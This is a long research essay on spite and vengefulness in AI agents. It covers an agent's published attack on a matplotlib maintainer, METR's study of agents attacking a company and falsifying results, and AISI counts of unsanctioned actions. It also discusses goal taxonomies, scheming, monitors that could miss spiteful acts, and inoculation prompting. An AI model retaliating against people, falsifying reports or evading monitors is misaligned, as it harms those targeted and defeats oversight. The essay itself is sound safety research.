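During the attack, some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own task. Their messages show that they were gathering information for the other agents. In some cases, they also believed that they had already seen a forbidden flag and faced disqualification, so they had less to lose. An observer who saw only that they had accepted a risk to themselves while helping to attack a company might suspect spite.

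METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, far more evidence than anyone has for the matplotlib case. But it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The data missed a small part of the activity, and agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. METR could have missed a few hostile agents among the 700, but they wouldn't change the explanation for the attack as a whole.

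### Why incidents are weak evidence of motive

An attack like Rathbun's is stronger evidence of vengefulness if agents without a grudge rarely do the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 agent in 100 is vengeful and that a vengeful agent publishes an attack after half of all refusals. If other agents do so after a fifth of refusals, an attack multiplies the odds that its author is vengeful by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, which raises the probability from 1% to about 2.5%. If other agents attack after only one refusal in 1,000, the odds rise by a factor of 500 and the probability rises to about 83%.

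Nobody has measured how often AI agents with no wish to hurt anyone attack people, and an operator's instructions could change that rate a lot. A file that tells an agent to push back and call things out should make such attacks more common.

An AI agent could also appear spiteful because it is imitating a familiar kind of story. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes Rathbun's attack, which begins with the agent's first rejected contribution to matplotlib, lists good reasons for rejection that it says didn't apply, and adds "Let that sink in". People have written many blog posts like this, and a model that continues one in the usual way will supply a villain and a call to resist, whatever its own dispositions are. The wording is therefore much weaker evidence of spite than the agent's decision to investigate Shambaugh and publish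 the post, though an aggrieved blogger would do that too.

A person may also have written the supposedly autonomous text. 404 Media points out that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a lot of human activity presented as impressive AI behaviour. In Rathbun's case, the main evidence that no human instructed the attack is the activity data and the word of an anonymous operator who had reason to deny instructing it. News coverage introduced further errors. The technology site Ars Technica withdrew its article about the attack because it contained quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh.

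Reporting is also selective, because an agent that politely accepts a refusal isn't newsworthy. METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from a test or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These cases show that such misbehaviour recurs, but we can't tell how often without also counting the times agents behaved well.

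AISI's figures are more useful because they include the uneventful runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. One agent's choice may therefore have added several runs to the count.

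The matplotlib case has no comparison, but an obvious one would be a refusal on technical grounds. The maintainers could have refused the code that way, since they later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth having. An agent that objected only to discrimination would have had no reason to attack Shambaugh for such a refusal, but one that resented any refusal, or would do anything to get its code accepted, might have attacked him anyway.

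Researchers could stage both kinds of refusal in a closed copy of GitHub, with and without the combative lines in SOUL.md. They would first have to find out which model wrote the attack, since the operator had switched between models from several companies, partly to keep any one company from seeing everything the agent did. For serious incidents, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Such access would help with an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the developer ran the agents itself, but would be much harder to arrange for an anonymous hobbyist's agent.

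## Why do lists of possible AI goals rarely include spite?

Anyone who investigates an incident like Rathbun's attack starts with some idea of what an AI agent might want. Several researchers have published lists of possible goals, hoping to predict how AI systems will behave once they are more capable or less closely watched. Their categories do not include spite, vengefulness or sadism, though most of the lists allow for them.

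### Where hostility could fit

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions two early classifications. Ajeya Cotra distinguished sycophants, which want approval, from schemers, which behave well in training so that they can pursue some other goal later. Joe Carlsmith distinguished systems that want reward for its own sake from those that earn it as a means to something else, such as power. Both distinctions help explain why an AI might do well in training despite having the wrong goals. An AI that hid a wish to hurt people would count as a schemer, but we would not know from that label that it wanted to hurt people.

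Mallen and Shlegeris, in their behavioral selection model (December 2025), ask which motives would make an AI act in ways that training preserves. They describe three families:

- Fitness-seekers want to influence how the AI behaves after release, or want something that leads closely to such influence, such as a high reward.
- Schemers want something that this influence would help them bring about.
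- Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that together produce the behaviour that training favours.

A wish to hurt people doesn't fit the fitness-seeker category, but it could be a schemer's ultimate goal, since the definition doesn't restrict what a schemer wants. It could also be part of a kludge if, for example, an AI had learned from competitive games to want its opponents to fail.

Mallen calls the three families "central but non-exhaustive", so the list doesn't rule out spite. But *Fitness-Seekers* subdivides only the first family. One type wants reward for a whole task, another wants the reward that follows from a single action, and a third wants to be deployed even if that means giving up reward. Mallen suspects that narrow motives further removed from selection are less dangerous, partly because they involve less ambition.

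*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a longer list. Kokotajlo and two colleagues, Thomas and Eli, estimated how likely each of six kinds of goal was to feature prominently in the behaviour of Agent-3, an imaginary AI that can do the work of a research engineer. Several kinds can do so at once, so the estimates add up to more than 100%. The last column, which is not part of the forecast, gives a hostile motive that would fit each heading.

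| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli | Hostile motive that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the written specification asks for | 25% | 5% | 40% | None, unless the developers ask for it |
| What the developers intend | 15% | 30% | 40% | None, unless the developers intend it |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% | Punishing small breaches of a rule too harshly |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% | Wanting to beat others, if reward depends on rank |
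| Things that usually go with reward, or are useful for many goals | 50% | 80% | 50% | Wanting opponents to fail |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% | Vengefulness learned from fiction or adopted as a moral view |

Kokotajlo's examples of "other" goals include science fiction stereotypes about AI, conclusions the system reaches by moral reasoning, an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent mind might discover, and whatever goal is simplest. Hostility is not among them, although all three forecasters gave "other" goals at least a 50% chance of being important.

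Vengefulness also resembles what Kokotajlo calls an if-else compromise, in which an AI pursues different goals in different circumstances. For example, an AI could be helpful to everybody until it believed someone had wronged it. The forecasters gave if-else compromises a probability of 80% to 90%, though that estimate covered combinations of any of the six kinds of goal.

Other writers come closer to naming hostile motives. Hammond and colleagues include vengefulness and spitefulness among the traits that competition might produce. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines models that rebel because they have read about rebellious AIs, decide that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals, or develop violent or paranoid personalities. He says that none of these is "power-seeking, exactly". Exterminating people for eating animals would be punitive, and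 perhaps vengeful, though he uses neither word.

### Classifying goals by their origin

Spite is rarely listed partly because most of these headings describe how a goal is related to training. The goal may be what the developers wrote, what they meant, what earned reward, or something that tended to accompany reward. Spite describes what a goal is about, so it does not fit among these headings, just as French would not fit in a list of the ways people learn languages. This does not make spite any less likely, because a spiteful goal could have several of these origins.

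Kokotajlo, however, departs somewhat from this kind of classification. He suggests that an AI might come to want things for their own sake because they were often useful in training. For example, it might become curious because learning is often useful, or develop a drive to accumulate resources for the same reason. It might also come to dislike sameness, as a bored person does, because repetition is often a sign of being stuck.

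The same reasoning supports a drive to retaliate, since retaliation can deter agents that would otherwise take advantage of the AI. But Kokotajlo's three examples would help even an AI that works alone, whereas retaliation is useful only if there are other agents to deter.

### Does the goal matter if every goal leads to power?

Another reason not to ask what an AI wants is that the argument that AIs will seek power doesn't specify what they want it for. Carlsmith's version has six steps, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Powerful AI agents will become possible to build, and people will have strong incentives to build them. Building well-aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people, and this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost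 all control, which will be a catastrophe.

Some writers think the details of a goal will matter even less as AI becomes more capable. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to Amodei, argues that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, and that the psychological complexity of today's models should disappear as their limitations do. A comment on the reply quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples would produce the same results as one that wanted only paperclips. The commenter adds that if an AI has many wishes, almost all of the universe will go to the one whose value levels off most slowly as it gets more resources.

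Thorstad objects that an agent won't necessarily take power just because power would help it achieve its goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. For the argument to lead to a prediction of catastrophe, an AI must be willing to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power. Thorstad suggests that the AI might mind disempowering people far less than it should, or might value some other goal so much that achieving it would outweigh the harm.

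Spite fits the first description and goes further, because a spiteful AI counts at least some of the harm as a benefit. Suppose seizing power would give an AI 5 units of whatever else it wants and do people 100 units of harm. An altruistic AI with a λ of −0.1 counts the harm as a loss of 10 and leaves people alone. An indifferent AI counts only its gain of 5. A spiteful AI with a λ of 0.1 counts the harm as a gain of 10, so it values the seizure at 15. Power may be useful for almost any goal, but whether an agent harms people to get it depends partly on how it values that harm.

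The argument about paperclips and staples also works less well if one of the wishes concerns people. Suppose an AI controls 1,000 galaxies and values each galaxy of paperclips at 1. It also gets a value of 10 ln s from using s galaxies to thwart people, so each additional galaxy spent on thwarting them is worth less than the one before. The AI does best when one more galaxy would be worth the same in either use:

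10/s = 1, so s = 10.

The commenter is right that almost everything goes to one wish, since paperclips get 990 galaxies. But the AI uses the other 10 to thwart people, which an observer who described it as a paperclip maximiser would have missed.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* also states that some misaligned motivations are much more dangerous than others, and it proposes that developers try to control which kind emerges. Its example of a worst case is long-term power-seeking, and it doesn't treat hostility as a separate concern.

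### Reasons to think spite unlikely

A goal that refers to other people's wishes may be too specific to arise by chance. Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which a small neural network learned to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right area. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past it towards the top-right corner. A network with the goal of reaching cheese in that corner and avoiding it everywhere else would have done equally well in training, but this one had learned something simpler. Kokotajlo's explanation is that some goals are easier for networks to learn than others.

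Spite might seem too contrived to include in a list of possible AI goals, because a spiteful system has to recognise other agents, represent what they want, and value the opposite. If each yes-or-no choice needed to specify a goal halves its probability, a goal that requires 20 such choices has a probability of about one in a million.

This argument works well for a system that starts with no concept of other people's wishes, but an AI assistant has to work out what its users want in order to help them. Once it can do that, wanting to frustrate them differs from wanting to help them mainly in direction. Training pushes strongly towards helping, and this seems a better reason to doubt that an assistant would become spiteful towards everyone. Training may do less to prevent vengefulness, since raters may approve of harshness towards wrongdoers.

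Macé and colleagues would count it heavily against their concern if networks trained extensively alongside other agents whose interests partly conflict with their own still didn't learn goals that depend on whether others get what they want. They say they might then abandon this line of work.

Some writers also expect an AI's motives to be unlike any human's. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the worry that training will produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to highly rewarded behaviour. *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* (from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) argues that language models already look "weird and inhuman" in mildly unusual situations, even though developers train them to seem like normal people.

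If that view is right, there is little reason to expect an AI to share a particular human vice. Amodei instead takes the persona view described earlier, that models inherit humanlike motives from pretraining. This makes human vices a natural place to look for an AI's faults. Much of the disagreement about how likely spite is could depend on which view better describes powerful AI.

Thorstad gives another reason for doubt, which applies to extreme misalignment in general. Developers no longer have to give an AI its goals as crude formulas, because language models understand a good deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. A model that understands why cruelty is wrong may be less likely to learn to be cruel by mistake.

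*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disputes this kind of evidence, arguing that a model's answers about friendliness reveal little about whether it is friendly. Its example is AI-induced psychosis, in which chatbots behave destructively towards vulnerable users in ways that the same chatbots readily describe as bad. Moral understanding would also do less to prevent vengefulness than to prevent indiscriminate cruelty, since many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

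The strongest reason to doubt that competition would make a model spiteful may be that much of current training gives it nobody to harm. Agent-3 learns from video games, mathematics and coding problems, computer tasks, and records of earlier AIs doing research. Apart from some of the games, few of these tasks would reward it for making someone else fail. Developers could change this by training more agents together. The lack of anyone to harm has little bearing on whether a model could learn vengefulness from human text.

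### Reasons that only explain the omission

The remaining explanations are about the people who write the lists, so they shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely an AI is to be spiteful.

Some writers may avoid words such as "spite" because they sound too emotional for a machine. It is sensible not to assume that an AI feels what a person would feel, but spite in Taylor's behavioural sense doesn't require any feeling. The existing lists also compare AIs to people. "Sycophant" and "schemer" describe human characters, and Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might develop an analogue of boredom.

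Few researchers work on s-risks, and those who do have the most reason to distinguish a hostile AI from an indifferent one. Someone who expects an indifferent AI to kill everyone already has enough reason to try to prevent a takeover, so whether some AIs would also want people to suffer may seem a minor question, even to a researcher who thinks it possible.

Some researchers may also deliberately avoid writing about spiteful AIs because future models will learn from what they write. Kokotajlo cites a preliminary experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. Whether models tried to get reward against their instructions seemed to depend partly on whether they had read documents claiming that AIs tend to reward hack. But a few technical discussions of spite probably pose little danger, since Tice and colleagues found that adding many stories of AIs behaving badly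 to training data had little effect. The same concern also applies to articles about power-seeking, which researchers publish freely, so it can't explain why they would leave out spite in particular.

### What the omission costs

Leaving a motive off the list can prevent an investigator from recognising it. Suppose an AI agent secretly destroys a former rival's work, giving up some of its own resources and gaining nothing. An investigator considers three possible motives. For each one, the table gives invented figures for how likely the motive was beforehand and how likely an agent with that motive would be to act this way.

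| Motive | Probability beforehand | Chance of the act | Probability afterwards | Probability afterwards if spite isn't on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 60% | 1% | 25.4% | 44.1% |
| Reward-seeking | 38% | 2% | 32.2% | 55.9% |
| Spite | 2% | 50% | 42.4% | 0% |

To get the new probability of spite, the investigator multiplies its earlier probability by the chance of the act, then divides by the sum of the same product for all three motives:

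(0.02 × 0.50) / (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.38 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.50) = 0.0100 / 0.0236 ≈ 0.42.

Spite began as a remote possibility and has become the most likely of the three. If it isn't on the list, its probability stays at zero, and the other two motives absorb the evidence. After a second, independent act of the same kind, spite would rise to 96% with the full list. With the shorter list, the investigator would be 72% confident in reward-seeking and therefore more confident in the wrong explanation than before. (In practice, the two acts might not be independent, because the same instruction or persona could have caused both.)

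A careful investigator might notice that neither motive on the shorter list explains the act well. If those were the only possible motives, the act had only about a 1.4% chance of happening. But anyone who monitors thousands of agents will see unlikely things happen, so the investigator could easily dismiss the poor fit as a fluke.

An "other" category in a list of goals is of limited help because it doesn't predict any particular behavior. Suppose the investigator gives "other" the 2% probability that belonged to spite, but thinks an AI with some unspecified goal would commit the first act only 3% of the time. Seeing that act then raises the probability of "other" to just 4%. To learn more from it, the investigator would have to consider spite as a separate possibility.

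Leaving spite out does little harm if it is very unlikely to begin with. If the calculation started with a 0.1% probability of spite instead of 2%, with the difference added to reward-seeking, a single act would raise the probability of spite only to about 3%. An investigator with good reason to consider spite that unlikely could set it aside until more evidence appeared.

Lists also influence which tests developers design. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own parameters and training process inside an isolated container. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, which would reveal its motive. An AI that wanted to hurt people outside the container would have no reason to do this and might pass. To tempt that AI, developers would have to offer it a victim it believed was real.

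Proposed remedies also depend on these lists. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, discussed earlier, proposes granting AIs' easily met wishes in return for cooperation, and names reward-seeking or fitness-seeking as the most notable candidate for such a wish. Developers who considered only those motives could easily overlook that an AI might object to the arrangement because people benefit from it.

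### Would a spiteful AI seek power anyway?

One possible defence of these lists is that people have a great many vices, and a list containing envy, pride, laziness and all the rest would not tell developers where to start. Kokotajlo similarly objects to most goals under "other" because it is hard to tell a plausible story about why an AI would develop any specific one. Another possible defence is that a spiteful AI would still need power to do much damage, so monitoring an AI and limiting its access should offer some protection whatever it wants.

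The point about power is largely right if the AI is patient. An AI that wanted to hurt people as much as possible over many years would have reason to gather resources and hide its intentions, like any other schemer. The power-seeking frame would predict most of its behaviour until it had enough power. But the frame leaves out the AI's motive, so it can't predict what the AI would do to people once they were no longer in its way.

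An impulsive AI would fit the frame less well. A vengeful AI with a λ of 0.5 towards someone who crossed it would give up 4 of its 10 units of resources to make that person lose 10. A developer who expected it to protect its position would wrongly predict restraint. Claude gave up its leverage in a similar way when researchers strongly steered it towards anger. A monitor that looked only for attempts to gain access or avoid shutdown could miss such an act.

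The objection about vices is also reasonable, but it applies to some vices more than others. A motive belongs on the list if there is a plausible account of how training could produce it and if it leads to dangerous behaviour that the other motives listed don't explain. Laziness probably fails the second test. The case for spite is stronger, because Macé and colleagues offer several accounts of how it could arise, and a wish for power or reward doesn't easily explain why an AI would do harm that leaves it worse off. Those accounts are still mostly theoretical, which is a reason to give spite a low probability.

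Adding spite need not make the lists much longer. A single entry for other-regarding preferences would cover both kindness and spite. Forecasters could then estimate separately how likely an AI is to have a positive or a negative λ, and towards whom.

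## Can developers reduce these motives without making AI systems easy to exploit?

Developers could try to make AI systems less spiteful by changing the parts of training that might produce spite. Macé and colleagues propose changing how developers score agents, which training tasks they include and which human examples the agents learn to copy, but they present these as ideas and report no experiments. They also want AI systems to punish some uncooperative behaviour, so developers can't simply train away every hostile act.

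### Changing the scores, tasks and examples

The simplest change is to select agents by their own scores instead of their rank, so that sabotaging a rival no longer helps an agent survive. But agents could still gain from intimidation. In the earlier model of two competing firms, a spiteful firm earned more in absolute terms because its rival backed down. Macé and colleagues therefore also suggest removing tasks in which toughness makes others yield, or giving agents some reward for benefiting each other.

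The quantity game shows how large that reward might have to be. Suppose the developer adds a fraction w of the rival's profit to each firm's score. If firm 2 is selfish, it produces (1 − q₁)/2, and the price is also (1 − q₁)/2. Firm 1's score is then

q₁(1 − q₁)/2 + w(1 − q₁)²/4,

which is highest when 1 − 2q₁ = w(1 − q₁). A selfish firm produces 1/3, and that is the best choice only if w = 1/2. So the developer would have to credit each firm with half its rival's profit just to bring the stable λ down from 1/3 to zero. Customers would lose from the change, since the price would rise from 0.250 to 0.333.

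Developers could also replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. In a bargaining game, one deal might give the model and its partner 6 points each, and another might give the model 5 and its partner 2. If only winning counts, the model should choose the second deal. If it is scored on its own points, it should choose the first, and a model with λ above 1/4 would lose reward by choosing the second. Zero-sum training leaves λ undetermined, but scoring the model on its own points discourages spite here. Macé and colleagues make an exception for safety methods that depend on opposition, such as debate, in which AIs criticise each other's arguments to help people judge them.

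Developers can filter the transcripts and ratings from which a model learns people's habits. In the earlier example, 200 out of 1,000 transcripts showed a buyer retaliating at a loss. A filter that caught 180 of them would leave 20 among 820, and a model trained on the rest would retaliate about 2% of the time instead of 20%. Ratings can need less filtering. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer a harsher reply and the developer discards 20 of their ratings, 40 ratings remain on each side and training no longer favours either reply.

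None of this would catch a harsh rule that is never applied during training, such as grim trigger between agents that always cooperate. Macé and colleagues suggest searching for inputs that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses. For example, a second model could write thousands of disputes for the purchasing system, keep those that drew the harshest reactions and write variations on them.

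Developers would need to penalise spite without penalising justified punishment, but researchers have yet to develop a test that distinguishes the two. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that naively training a model to behave well could just make its misbehaviour harder to detect.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting takes a less obvious approach. The developer keeps the bad examples and adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the procedure:

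1. Take training examples that show an unwanted trait along with a wanted one.
2. Put a short instruction before each example that asks for the unwanted trait.
3. Train the model on the examples as usual.
4. Remove the instruction when people use the model.

In a simple demonstration, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals.

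Tan and colleagues then tried the method on emergent misalignment, using training data that showed insecure code, cheating on tasks or unpopular tastes in art. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In the insecure code experiment, an instruction that described subtle errors in the model's code also worked, but a similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not the errors did not.

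Their explanation is that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Suppose the purchasing system assigns a 1% probability to a buyer retaliating. Training then penalises it by −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, for each transcript in which the buyer retaliates. If an instruction to act vengefully raises that probability to 90%, the penalty falls to about 0.1, leaving little for training to correct.

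In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions which elicit the bad behaviour more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterwards. The method can also add to the effect of good examples in pretraining. Such examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment in Tice and colleagues' experiments, but *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, both in models pretrained with such examples and in one without them.

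But suppressing a behaviour doesn't necessarily teach a better one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that models trained with inoculation prompting seldom learned to correct a user's false claim. An AI trained only to stop taking revenge might likewise not learn how to deal with someone who cheats.

### When the behaviour comes back

The unwanted behaviour can also return when a prompt contains a cue from the model's training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation prompting and other common remedies for emergent misalignment. They asked models ordinary questions and then versions that contained such a cue. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

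| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes among good recipes | 0% | 8.7% (one question, about boredom on a fishing trip) |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code among good chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chat answers | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
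| GPT-4.1, answers that fit Hitler's biography, with inoculation | 6% | 13% |

These results also suggest that if a filter missed a few vengeful transcripts, a purchasing system trained on the filtered data might be forgiving in most disputes but vindictive in ones that resembled those transcripts.

After inoculation, an instruction that forbids a behavior can also trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to inoculate it against taking on Hitler's identity. The resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the training instruction. They also did so in a substantial share of answers when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A company that told its inoculated AI never to take revenge might therefore prompt it to do so.

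*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to predict which instructions will revive the behaviour. Instructions tended to revive it more strongly when they produced internal activity closer to that produced by the training instruction. Similarity in wording alone was a weaker predictor.

Training a model on answers it wrote itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works, seems to help. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When given the training instruction, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem, but neither change removed it. Inoculating a model earlier, between pretraining and its training as an assistant, didn't avoid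 it either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a cue raised misalignment from 21% to 51% on one set of tests and from 17% to 37% on another.

Inoculation prompting can also weaken wanted traits. According to Riché and Warncke's *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a model may learn to show all the traits in its training examples, good and bad, only when it sees the instruction used in training. Varying the wording of the instruction restored more of the good trait but also more of the bad one.

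In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduced both side effects with a small set of examples that showed only the wanted trait. These examples were 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. They paired them with varied instructions that did not ask for the bad trait, and inoculated the rest of the data. Across six combinations of models and traits, the models showed the bad trait without being asked less often than after ordinary inoculation, and on average they kept more of the good one.

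For vengefulness, the clean examples could show buyers responding firmly but proportionately to a broken agreement. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that treating bad examples as clean did much more damage than inoculating clean ones, so a developer who is unsure whether a response is vengeful should inoculate it.

An instruction may also fail to bring out the trait, because many assistants refuse to be hateful on request. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead train a small set of additional parameters on the bad trait. They attach this adapter, keep it fixed while the model learns its task, and then remove it. The method suppressed hate speech in a model that had refused to produce it on request, whereas inoculation prompting did not. The simplest version also left fewer and weaker cues that revived bad behaviour, but it kept less of the wanted trait. The overall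 size of the improvement is uncertain.

None of these experiments used spite as the unwanted trait. *inoculation prompting open questions and my research* lists reward hacking, sycophancy and toxicity among the traits researchers have tried, and notes that many others remain untested. An instruction against malice in general reduced emergent misalignment, but the questions usually used to test for it don't measure spite. A direct test could start from the training Taylor describes, in which models learn to behave spitefully in simple scenarios. Researchers could inoculate one copy of a model during that training and train another without inoculation, then compare how much each would pay to hurt a stranger in a money-burning game.

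### Shaping the reasons a model tries out

Reinforcement learning rewards what a model does, regardless of its reasons. In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) argue that a model explores reasons as well as actions during this training. They use "reason" or "motivation" to mean a fairly general internal feature that helps determine how the model behaves across situations, and they make no claim about feelings.

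Suppose the purchasing system gets a refund by threatening to cancel a contract. In its written reasoning, it might justify the threat on the grounds that the refund will keep the factory running, or that the supplier deserves to be humiliated. The threat earns the same reward either way, and training may strengthen the reasoning along with the threat. Systems trained on these two kinds of reasoning would then behave differently in a dispute where humiliating the supplier gained nothing.

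Riché, Gillioz and colleagues list several ways developers could try to influence which reasons the model explores, including giving it instructions, discarding attempts with unwanted reasoning, and steering its internal activity away from unwanted personas. Developers could also give the model a way to report tasks that reward bad behaviour. Or they could train it beforehand on documents in which tough competitors are decent people, so that learning to compete would be less likely to bring out a malicious persona.

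The main advantage is that the model can still earn the full reward, so training puts less pressure on it to get around the restriction. However, a model could learn to give kind reasons while other motives drove its behaviour. Discarding hostile attempts might not help either, since models have sometimes picked up a trait from examples that researchers had filtered to remove it. Very heavy reinforcement learning might also create motives that have little to do with personas. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues call the existing evidence "suggestive rather than decisive", because no experiment has cleanly separated the effect of exploring different reasons from that of exploring different actions.

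### Why would this work if alignment fails?

Developers who could reliably give an AI the goals they intended would have little need for separate measures against spite, so Macé and colleagues expect these measures to matter most when alignment fails. Developers might still be able to prevent spite after losing control of an AI's other goals, because avoiding one kind of bad goal may be easier than producing a particular good one. Macé and colleagues consider two ways in which training might achieve this.

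In the first case, called high path-dependence, the order in which an AI learns things affects which goal it ends up with. Early in training, the AI picks up rough motives that help it score well, such as "get parts cheaply" or "hurt anyone who outbids me". Some of these later settle into a coherent goal. By then, the AI understands its training well enough to know that behaving as its developers want will get it released, so it behaves that way whatever its goal is. Later training may therefore leave the goal unchanged, and developers would have to act before it settles.

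For that to work, developers must be able to predict which early motives a training process will produce, and whether those motives will lead to a more or less spiteful final goal. Macé and colleagues say they might give up if research showed that either prediction was impossible. For instance, researchers might find that AIs never end up with an intrinsic wish to hurt others, even when they learned early on to harm others in many situations. That would make the early measures pointless, but it would also be good news, since AIs would not become spiteful in this way.

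In the second case, low path-dependence, the early motives have no lasting effect. The result depends only on which behaviour scores best and on the network's inductive biases (its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others that score equally well). Developers could then influence the goal by choosing what to score. An AI that took its score as its goal would want to make money if they scored its profits, and to beat its competitors if they scored its rank. People want neither goal from it, but wanting to make money isn't spiteful.

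This also depends on two conditions. First, the inductive biases must not favour an AI that pretends to share the training objective, since such an AI could score perfectly while wanting something else, including other people's misery. Second, the goal must carry over to new situations as the developers expect. Otherwise, an AI that learned to make money in training might want its competitors to go bankrupt, if making money had always coincided with their going bankrupt.

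The experiments on conditional misalignment suggest that the order of training matters. On questions with a cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when it was trained on insecure code and then on good chat, compared with 22.3% when it was trained on a mix of one part insecure code to four parts chat. The later training largely overrode the earlier training in this case, but the amounts of data may also have differed. The model was also not protecting a goal of its own, so the experiment provides little evidence about the first case.

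### Would others take advantage of a less spiteful AI?

An AI that shares human values might get worse deals from hostile competitors if its developers made it less spiteful. The earlier model, in which agent 1 makes a single demand and only agent 2 knows its cost of fighting, suggests how much worse. Suppose a developer reduces agent 2's spite weight from 0.5 to zero.

| What agent 1 believes about agent 2 | Agent 1's demand before → after | Chance of a fight before → after |
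|---|---|---|
| The truth, both before and after | 0.50 → 0.55 | 25% → 25% |
| That it is indifferent throughout | 0.55 → 0.55 | 62.5% → 25% |
| That it is spiteful throughout | 0.50 → 0.50 | 25% → 0% |

Making an AI less spiteful reduces its bargaining power only if its competitors notice the change. Macé and colleagues expect that competitors often won't react much, because they may not know what shaped the AI's preferences or may have already committed to a strategy. If the AI is misaligned, people also have less reason to mind that it gets a bad deal. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

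Their reply is weakest for an AI whose developers publish how they train it, because a competitor could read about the change and demand more. The developers would then have to decide whether having fewer fights with opponents who hadn't noticed the change was worth getting slightly worse terms from those who had.

If an AI never punished anyone, its partner in the repeated game described earlier could cheat in every round, earning 5 points each time while the AI got nothing. Retaliating for two rounds and then forgiving would deter this. As long as the game is likely to continue, the AI has a reason to retaliate even if it doesn't want to hurt anyone, because it gains from its partner's future cooperation.

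Deterrence without spite is harder in a final encounter, when an AI that is indifferent to the other party's welfare has no reason to carry out a threat that would set back its own goals. Developers could commit the AI to imposing certain limited penalties, which would make its threats credible without a general taste for revenge. But they would also want it to abandon a penalty imposed by mistake, and a competitor might then try to persuade it that every penalty was a mistake. Removing sadism should weaken deterrence much less, because a threat works by putting something the target wants at risk, whether or not the target would suffer.

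Companies could put such limits in the documents that describe how their AIs should behave, and train the AIs on those documents. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) loosely describes AI companies' current aim as constrained instruction-following. An AI with that aim would have no reason to avenge an insult to itself, but it might carry out a user's revenge unless a constraint forbade it. A useful constraint would therefore have to state who may order a penalty, how large it may be and when it must end. Before release, testers could check whether the AI follows the constraint by giving it the option to impose a harsher penalty than allowed, or by revealing halfway through that the supposed cheat was innocent.

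### Could research on malice spread it?

Studying cruel AIs might make them more likely, by drawing attention to an idea few people would otherwise consider. This is a serious objection if a deliberately cruel AI is very unlikely to begin with, because even a small increase in the risk could outweigh the benefit of the research. Nobody knows how publicity affects the spread of sadism among people. For AIs, the small effect of bad examples in Tice and colleagues' experiment is somewhat reassuring.

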